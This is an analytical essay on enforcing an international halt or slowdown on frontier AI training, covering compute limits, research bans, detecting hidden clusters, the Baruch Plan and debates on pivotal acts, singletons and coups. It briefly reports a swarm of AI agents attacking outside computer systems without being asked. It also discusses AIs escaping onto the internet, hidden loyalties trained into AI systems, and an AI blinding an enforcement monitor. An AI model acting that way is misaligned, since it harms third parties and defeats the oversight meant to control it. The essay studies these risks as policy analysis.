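Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses. The limits are strict by present standards. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit for a new model, and between 50 and 100 models were over that limit in mid-2025. Many of those have open weights, so the draft can't stop people from using them. The 10^23 limit is meant to stop people from improving them much.

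Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Developers could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars.

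Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Those chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore train small models but could not practically train a forbidden one. Governments would have 120 days to bring every larger cluster into a declared site. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models, while inspectors checked the sites with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the declared work. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables. If inspectors couldn't verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

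Inspectors would follow new AI chips from the fab to the data centre, and any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty.

Members could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. The treaty's council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Each could therefore apparently block inspections of its own sites, though both would keep spying on each other.

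Members would usually respond to a state that broke the rules with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips. That member would have to explain its actions publicly, and the others would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression. This arrangement keeps the threat behind MAIM and adds inspectors, which MAIM lacked.

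### How fast a fixed limit wears out

A limit in FLOP holds back AI only while a given amount of computation produces about the same ability. Suppose that efficiency multiplies by *a* every year. After *t* years, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has *a*^*t* times the effective compute of one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. To hold effective compute constant, officials have to divide the limit by *a* every year:

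*L*(*t*) = 10^24 / *a*^*t*

The limit in FLOP that would keep effective compute constant:

| Years from the start | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^16 |

If efficiency triples every year and the limit stays at 10^24, developers can legally train models with 243 times as much effective compute after five years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the multiple is 7,776.

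A fixed limit therefore has much the same effect as a single act of destruction. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s running for three months perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 800 times the limit. For a developer used to runs of that size, the limit is like losing all but one in 800 of its chips, so *r* = 1/800 in the formula for recovery time. A legal run would match the old ones after 6.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, 3.7 years if sixfold, or 16.5 years if 1.5-fold.

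The draft lets the technical body propose lower limits and test whether models trained within the current limits are becoming dangerous. But it sets no timetable for lowering the limits, and either the United States or China can veto a change. In an emergency the body's director-general can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If efficiency kept tripling, the two governments would have to agree to a large cut nearly every year, while developers in both countries argued that the old limit had done no harm.

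### When the limit reaches ordinary computers

Officials would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips. At threefold a year, one H100 could do after two and a half years what sixteen can do at the start. A top gaming card could do the same about a year later, since Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's arithmetic speed. The real date would probably be later still, because gaming cards have much less memory than data-centre chips and would be harder to use for this. After five years at that rate, a single H100 would reach the lowered training limit of 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP in about seven weeks. At sixfold a year, it would reach the corresponding limit in a day and a half.

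Inspectors can visit data centres, but not everyone who owns a gaming computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try. If the limits fell far enough to cover those computers, they would no longer want the limits enforced.

### Restricting the research

The other way to keep the limits working is to slow the research itself, which holds *a* close to 1. The draft restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training outside monitored sites, better AI chips and better ways to make them. The technical body would class each project as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that officials watch it. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply chips for it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

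A ban wouldn't have to stop every gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose officials are willing to lower the limit from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, the size that the draft leaves to hobbyists, but no further. They could then offset a 100-fold gain. Spread over thirty years, that is about 17 per cent a year. Over ten years it is about 58 per cent a year, which is close to the slow case of 1.5-fold. But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Two inventions of that size would cut it about 52-fold, leaving room for only about another 2-fold gain.

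A government might be able to keep progress that slow, because few people work at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law, so cutting off funding and publication would probably have a large effect. Inspectors who found an unapproved method in a monitored training run would have evidence of secret research. The limit on training would also help if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much past progress appeared only in very large runs.

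Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. A cluster of sixteen chips, which the halt would allow without monitoring, provides about 140,000 chip-hours a year, ten times what Prime Intellect's agents used to improve the speedrun record by 2 per cent.

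Those agents also show a gap in the draft. It restricts training but lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. A year later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. If he is right, an enforcer would have to check what people ask their models to do. Scher and colleagues expected this problem if the world waited too long, and warned that controls on the use of models would be more invasive.

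The halt would greatly restrict liberty even without that. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations thought to be risky. Governments would have to punish violations severely enough to deter them. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

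Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even in private work. Whether the US Constitution allows this is unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. They also cite American export controls on encryption, which lasted until 1996, but that is an awkward example because strong encryption spread anyway.

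The damage to science depends on where officials set the limits. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and would need work to exclude things like spellcheckers. Restrictions on chip manufacturing would probably affect more than AI, since manufacturers use some of the same processes to make phone chips. A university lecturer might not know whether teaching a new training method was legal until an official ruled on it.

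Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend these by comparing them with what they expect to happen without them. They think superintelligence developed by a company could put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Their argument persuades anyone who shares that expectation. Someone who expects AI to advance gradually, as Mazarr does, would see a permanent system for policing researchers, set up to prevent a danger that might never come.

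### Finding a secret project

Members would also have to believe that nobody was cheating. Researchers have published better estimates of how large a secret project could be than of how long it could stay hidden.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts 20.2 million AI chips produced and traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. The paper treats this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but nobody could rule it out with full confidence. How large a cluster could stay hidden depends on what intelligence agencies can detect by combining all their methods, which is hard to judge from public information.

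The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a negotiated slowdown, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it expects that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead investigators to many of the others. But the missing 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips would still be about 300,000. If they were all in one place and each was as good as an H100, those chips could complete a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP in a month. In practice, many of them would be scattered, broken or out of date.

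Smaller projects would have to stay hidden for longer. The same run would take two and a half years on 10,000 H100s and about 25 years on 1,000. If methods improved threefold a year, then after two years 10,000 chips could do the run in a little over three months. A secret project could also wait to start training until its methods were good enough.

The draft's timetable for registering clusters would have inspectors monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These targets assume that governments cooperate. Against a government that lies, Scher and colleagues rely mostly on intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections, and they would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They doubt that any large secret state project exists yet, which is one of their reasons for acting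 soon.

Electricity use may reveal a secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and that only about 500 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. But naval reactors can generate 130 megawatts, so a state might be able to hide the supply. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued while methods improved threefold a year, a project that needs 130 megawatts now would need about 50 kilowatts in five years, less than a large supermarket uses. Banning research on chips as well as methods would therefore help inspectors keep finding clusters.

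*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with site inspections and the records of firms that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. Several weak sources together should give much better evidence than any one of them. However, Iraq hid a large uranium enrichment effort for most of the 1980s while IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites.

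### Training spread over many sites

Inspectors could also miss a project that had no single large site. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training that one developer spreads over several data centres from training that many volunteers do together. Newer methods make both easier because they need much less communication between sites. Kryś and colleagues expect this to make projects harder to detect and shut down, and runs easier to split into parts that each stay under a reporting limit. They also see possible benefits, such as training on private data without collecting it in one place and preventing a few companies from controlling AI.

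Training runs spread across continents are still small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites models of up to 10 billion weights that startups have trained this way, about a hundredth the size of the largest open models. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier, but the paper warns that if they continue to scale, outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade. It also reports the most sceptical view, from a writer named Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing". He thinks governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

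Mueller's objection is strongest against a rule that covers only the largest data centres. The draft partly addresses it by requiring members to register any cluster larger than sixteen H100s and by banning research into training outside monitored sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates training over many sites with slow connections and concludes that compulsory registration makes evasion much harder and easier to detect. So the low limit on cluster size matters more here than the FLOP limit, and it would also be the first to apply to ordinary computers.

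### An extra year or two

A short delay can avoid most of these problems. Officials would not have to police research for a generation. If the training limit fell threefold a year, it would fall ninefold over two years, to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and officials might leave even that cut until later.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for a delay of about this length. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He had seen little value in the pause that some people proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By September 2026 he thought current models were an excellent source of evidence. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked outside computer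 systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports chip export controls and says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

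In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported modelling by the AI Futures Project in which the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that Amodei's measures would provide only a small part of the year or two he hoped for.

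Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. The comparison is fair if nobody can see the canyon's edge, but Amodei thinks developers can learn where it is by studying the models they have.

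Lifland wants many years and thinks that would require China's agreement, because the American lead is much shorter. *AI 2040*, the plan from his group, the AI Futures Project, is a compromise in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies would keep improving AI, but slowly and under inspection. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, gives about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. It also reports that he and his co-authors put the chance of adoption at 5 to 20 per cent.

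A slowdown would also create less incentive to cheat than a complete halt. A secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with legal projects that were still advancing. Under a complete halt nobody else would be advancing, so even a slow secret project could eventually take the lead.

### The case against a halt

In his second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

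A halt would sacrifice real benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a halt of several decades would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models and specialised medical AI, which would preserve some of those benefits, but they accept that others would be lost. They think a one-in-ten chance of human extinction outweighs the loss. They also concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, and defend a longer one mainly because nobody knows how much time alignment needs.

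Most of the evidence on feasibility supports the critics. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused even Amodei's proposed slowdown, and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign their draft. They suggest starting with hotlines, shared information about data centres and advance notice of large training runs, and hope leaders will go further once they understand the danger.

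A halt could also end suddenly, because the draft leaves the chips intact. A state that openly broke the agreement with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and finish a run of 8 × 10^26 in three months. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and their supply chain, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the longer warning was not clearly worth losing the chips' other uses, since they expect inspections to work. Destroying chips would give an enforcer more time to react, so it makes much more sense alongside standing enforcement than in place of it.

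Under the draft, a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and surrender its clusters or make them unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. If China or the United States gave notice but refused to give up its clusters, the other members would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power's data centres.

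## Who could keep a halt in force, and what power that gives them

No government has enforced a worldwide halt on AI, but the United States once held a dangerous new technology alone and had to decide what to do with its lead. It was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. Its officials knew that other countries would catch up, and some seriously proposed giving the technology to an international body, but they never got an agreement.

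### A four-year lead

In September 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only an international agreement could give security against the bigger bombs that would follow.

Many officials expected a much longer lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had only poor uranium ore and couldn't process it quickly (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). A joke in wartime Washington was that the Russians could never deliver a bomb in a suitcase, because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American planners, though it came at about the time Bush and Conant had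 predicted.

Groves even helped the Soviet Union a little. In August 1945 he supported publishing an official account of how the bomb worked, partly to set limits on what scientists could discuss in public. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. When Groves noticed that the first edition mentioned an unexpected problem in the American reactors, he removed the passage from the second. Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed the deletion.

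### What Baruch proposed

In early 1946 the State Department asked a group of experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer how to control atomic energy. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report assumed that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the system broke down. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

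President Truman gave the job of presenting the American plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted. Baruch made the plan tougher in his speech to the UN, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), calling for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and saying that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the whole system was working.

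Baruch also wanted the Authority to have the sole right to research atomic explosives. He argued that it could recognise misuse only if it knew more about the subject than anyone else, and that it would have to keep revising the line between dangerous and harmless work. The Authority would therefore have had the knowledge it kept from everyone else.

### Why the plan failed

The first stage of Baruch's plan was a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its research. Washington was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

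Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal under which every country would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The United States would have to disarm first, and the Americans were just as sure to refuse. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department, explains that Washington feared Soviet troops in Europe and would not give up its deterrent without adequate controls.

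The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, as Peter Kihss (1946) reported for the New York Herald Tribune. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union still had a veto in the Security Council and used it in June 1948, when the vote was nine to two, according to a State Department record.

A better negotiator would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned enough to threaten Moscow. By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and that his foreign minister, Vyacheslav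 Molotov, denounced Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

The dispute over the veto mattered less than it seemed at the time. Delegates privately called Baruch's clause removing it "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Removing the veto would have made punishment legal without giving anyone the strength to punish the Soviet Union.

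The American nuclear monopoly did not supply that strength either. The United States had fewer than twenty bombs in 1947. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, had found in 1945 that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets. Bombing could not reveal a secret laboratory, and to inspect the Soviet Union against its will the United States would have had to defeat and occupy it. By 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

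*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, finds that researchers who look to this history for guidance on AI mostly draw cautionary lessons from it. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a post on the blog Signore Galilei, concludes that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, such as the weaker atomic agency that governments set up in 1957. That is sensible advice about bombs, because at least four states, including North Korea, built them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and the world survived. It is less reassuring to anyone who thinks one unsafe AGI would be enough to end civilisation.

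Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too heavily on one case, and they list several ways it differs from AI. One of these matters for any promise to share. The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably retaliate. No such plateau is visible for AI, so the leader has even less reason to give up its lead than the United States had in 1946.

### What else the same power could do

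The first builder of AGI might have what the Americans lacked, a way to find and stop every forbidden project. Participants in the 2021 forum thread about melting the world's GPU farms discussed this possibility, and one asked whether Yudkowsky expected a major government, or a coalition of them, to back the team that melted the farms. Without that backing, the participant said, the nearest authority would arrest the team as soon as it acted, confiscate its AGI and make it work towards other goals.

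Yudkowsky answered that machines able to search the planet for GPU farms and melt them, without hurting anyone, could very probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. A government that sent the police would be risking its own weapons. He called getting into this position a real problem that he did not know how to solve, though far less hard than aligning the AI. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore than any large country knowingly going along.

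The questioner doubted that Singapore would be enough. A small state that had just destroyed a great deal of other people's property would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure, and several major governments would be tempted to seize the AGI and its makers. Someone replied that Singapore would be a much less attractive target for threats if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. This answers the worry about seizure well, but it does so by making the AGI's owners a world power, able to protect themselves from every government and therefore beyond any government's control.

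With or without nanomachines, a lasting enforcer has to find hidden projects by watching factories, power supplies and military sites in countries that don't want to be watched. It has to stop those projects over the objections of their owners, some of whom have armies, and keep doing so while opponents try to disable it. An organisation that could do this for thirty years could also find dissidents, disarm rivals or collect taxes.

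Enforcement through chips alone would give a narrower power. If chips needed a regular licence from a treaty body to keep working, that body could shut down AI projects but couldn't arrest anybody. The United States has had some of this narrower power over China since 2022, without governing China. Even so, a body that could switch off the world's AI chips would have considerable power over economies that depend on them.

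### Critch's objection to acting alone

Andrew Critch thought that planning such an act would do harm long before anyone carried it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he imagined an AI company that planned to use its first AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. Its rivals would learn of the plan, from departing staff if from no one else. Fearing for their property and perhaps their lives, they would race harder and take more risks. The company would also have to recruit people willing to attack others. Those people would distrust colleagues who had doubts, and if they ever got a powerful weapon, they would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them.

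Critch accepted much of the case for such an act. He agreed that unsafe AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first safe project let others continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. He also wanted humanity to have tools that could disable computers in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet. But he thought an AI company should not own those tools. The company could show its alarming results to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the industry.

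One commenter replied with the example of gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had heard plenty of ideas for banning it and seen plenty of frightening results, but they still hadn't banned it. He thought that aiming to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for the hostility it would cause. A year later he admitted that governments had moved marginally closer to stopping dangerous AI work and that he should lose some credit for his prediction. By late 2026 the evidence was still mixed, since Amodei was asking for a slowdown and President Trump had refused it.

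Another commenter asked what the successful team was supposed to do the next day. The commenter argued that every government would regard the team as an enemy, so it would need an AI that could defeat all their armed forces. It would then have to become the government, or control the existing ones, to keep society from collapsing. The commenter doubted that an AI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than a fully aligned one. When someone suggested that very persuasive propaganda might make military force unnecessary, the commenter replied that this would also be taking over the world. That is surely right, because people who obey after an AI has manipulated them have not consented.

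Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, gives his alternative. Suppose the world wants a network of devices that shut down any equipment running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act for a single institution to impose the network, but a pivotal *process* for several states and companies to each build part of it within their own jurisdictions. With a process, nobody would have the same reason to panic, because no single institution would change the whole world at once.

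Yudkowsky asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run these devices. He asked how it would monitor every computer and what it would do to countries that refused. If it used AI drones against those countries' leaders, he wanted to know who would control the drones and whether the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He complained that Critch's version sounded gentler only because Critch had left those parts vague.

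If each country ran the devices on its own territory, nobody would control all of them. But a country that hosted a rogue project could switch its devices off, and the others would have to accept this or force it to turn them back on. Critch's process avoids a dictatorship as long as nearly every country that matters agrees.

Two commenters worried that the enforcement system could be hacked. People couldn't watch every computer themselves, so other computers would have to do most of the monitoring. A program complicated enough to recognise a rogue AI, and updated often enough to keep up, would probably have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A capable attacker might therefore take control of the system, or an AI might blind it before anyone noticed. A false alarm could also cause the system to strike equipment in another country, which might treat the strike as an act of war.

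Some readers thought that Critch's process would be too slow. One of them distinguished an action that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. Waiting for a dozen institutions to agree makes a project less likely to cause a disaster, but a disaster may be more likely to follow if a careless rival is a few months behind. This objection is strongest when AGI is close and only one developer is careful, and much weaker when the alternative is a treaty that governments negotiate before anyone has AGI.

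### Singletons and the vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for the sort of enforcer that Yudkowsky described. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. Either a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he allowed that even a set of global norms could qualify if it included effective means of enforcing itself.

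In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gave the most general argument for wanting standing enforcement. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If atomic bombs had been easy to make in a kitchen, for example, some people would have used them, and no government could have caught all of those people in time.

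Bostrom thought that the world in its present condition would probably not survive a black ball, because police can't reliably prevent crimes by small groups and countries can't reliably solve problems together. He discussed two remedies, extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance among them. Which matters more depends on who can misuse the technology. If only large states can build AGI, an agreement among a few governments might be enough. If anybody with a gaming computer can build it, every country would need to watch its own citizens very closely, and other countries would need to know that it was.

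Every reduction in the compute that AGI requires would therefore move a halt from the first case towards the second. At the extreme, Bostrom imagined a "high-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it flags. He did not propose building this now, and he warned that creating the means of total control is risky even if the people who create them never intend to use them, because someone else may inherit them.

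A halt that lasted only until ordinary people could get the compute needed for AGI would never need the Panopticon. A longer halt might need something like it, though Scher and colleagues would give up their limits before resorting to that.

### Lock-in and coups

Past rulers with enormous power still died, quarrelled with their heirs or lost the support of their soldiers. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove these limits. An institution run by AI systems wouldn't age, and it could keep its goals from changing by storing an exact record of them, comparing many copies to correct errors, and consulting an AI that still understood the goals as the founders had. If it also had enough economic and military power that no outsider could overthrow it, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

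This would make a halt, and any mistake in it, very durable. However, the argument applies only to an enforcer that has AGI. A halt that binds everyone, including the enforcer, keeps anyone from getting the technology that makes lock-in possible. The exempt enforcer in Yudkowsky's example would have that technology from the first day. So would an AI equivalent of Baruch's Authority with the sole right to build AGI.

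An enforcer's own leaders might also turn its tools on the people they serve. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that anyone seizing power has always needed help from many people, and that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check. They identify three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems trained to have hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

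An agency that enforced a halt with advanced AI would pose all three dangers, and the third, exclusive access to powerful AI, would be its official purpose. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and give several parts of the state access to powerful AI so that no leader controls it alone. An international agency could copy these measures, for instance by requiring inspectors from rival countries to approve each use of force. But the inspectors might not find a well-hidden loyalty.

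An agency staffed by people would be slower and would miss more, but its employees could refuse to take part in a coup, or could tell a journalist about it. The draft treaty's human inspectors would therefore make enforcement weaker but help protect against a coup.

### Does enforcement need one permanent ruler?

A halt lasts as long as nobody who wants to end it is strong enough to do so. That can be because one enforcer is stronger than everyone else, or because the strongest states all want the halt to continue. The more of those states agree, the less power an enforcer needs. If the United States and China both wanted a halt, they would need a way to check each other's compliance and a way to stop smaller states and private groups, but neither would need to dominate the other. A team acting against the wishes of both would have to be stronger than both.

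Four arrangements cover most of the range between these extremes:

| Who enforces | How it could abuse the power | How it could collapse | How the halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single actor | Uses the same tools on anyone it dislikes | A revolt, a bad successor or theft of the tools | When the actor chooses or falls |
| An alliance | Members exploit countries outside it | The strongest members quarrel | The members decide for everyone |
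| A treaty body | Strong members bend the rules | A great power leaves | A vote or a breach |
| An actor that hands over power | Breaks its promise | Nobody agrees on who takes over | The new holders decide |

A single actor can move fastest because it needs no one else's agreement, but it has the worst record on everything after that. If it goes wrong, no one can remove it, and if it falls, all enforcement stops at once.

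An alliance can make a halt more likely to last, but it can also make abuse of the enforcement power more likely. Suppose that each of two allies has an independent 2 per cent chance every year of collapsing or losing interest. One ally alone would have about a 55 per cent chance of keeping up enforcement for thirty years. If either could enforce the halt without the other, the chance that at least one lasted would be about 79 per cent. If both were needed, it would be only about 30 per cent. But a second government able to enforce the halt could also abuse that power. If each ally had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 19 per cent.

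A treaty body would need the consent of both the United States and China, so the draft agreement would fail if either government changed its mind. Its members would have much less to fear from it than from a world ruler, because each would keep its own army. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than fifty years on similar terms. It has not fully stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers had their own reasons to support it, but it shows that ordinary governments can keep up an unpopular restriction for decades without a world ruler.

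A halt need not last forever to be useful. If researchers needed twenty or thirty years to make AGI safe, keeping a halt in force for that long would not require a permanent ruler. The case for a permanent enforcer would be much stronger if anyone could always build an unsafe AGI and no defence against it were possible.

Handing over power seems the best of the four, since one actor could move quickly and then give the tools to a more legitimate body. One commenter on Critch's first post suggested an advance contract under which everyone would stop if the first developer asked, and the first developer would treat them well in return. But nobody could make the first developer keep its side. Baruch's plan had the same weakness, because the United States promised to give up its bombs at the end of a process that it could abandon halfway.

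Powerful states sometimes keep such promises. The United States ended its occupation of Japan in 1952, though it kept bases there. By then it expected to gain more from an allied Japan than from an occupied one. An enforcer that had the world's only AGI might need allies much less.

A handover is therefore more believable if the first actor never has the whole capability. For example, it might control a way of detecting forbidden projects but depend on other governments to shut them down. This would also make the initial act weaker and slower, and people who expect another AGI within months would call such an act useless.

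### Who decides on the unlock

The lasting GPU ban in the 2021 thread was to hold until "an unlock", but nobody in the thread said who could lift it. The power to lift the ban might be the most important one in the arrangement, because whoever has it decides when AGI gets built, and possibly who builds it.

Different rules for unlocking produce different mistakes. Suppose that five governments each judge whether AGI has become safe enough to build. If it hasn't, each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that it has, and if it has, each has an 80 per cent chance of seeing this. If their errors are independent, the probabilities are as follows:

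| Rule | Unlock when AGI is unsafe | Unlock when AGI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government can unlock | 41% | Nearly 100% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 33% |

The first row is an example of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everybody. Majority voting does far better in this example. It would help real governments less, because they would read the same research and face the same companies, and so make similar mistakes.

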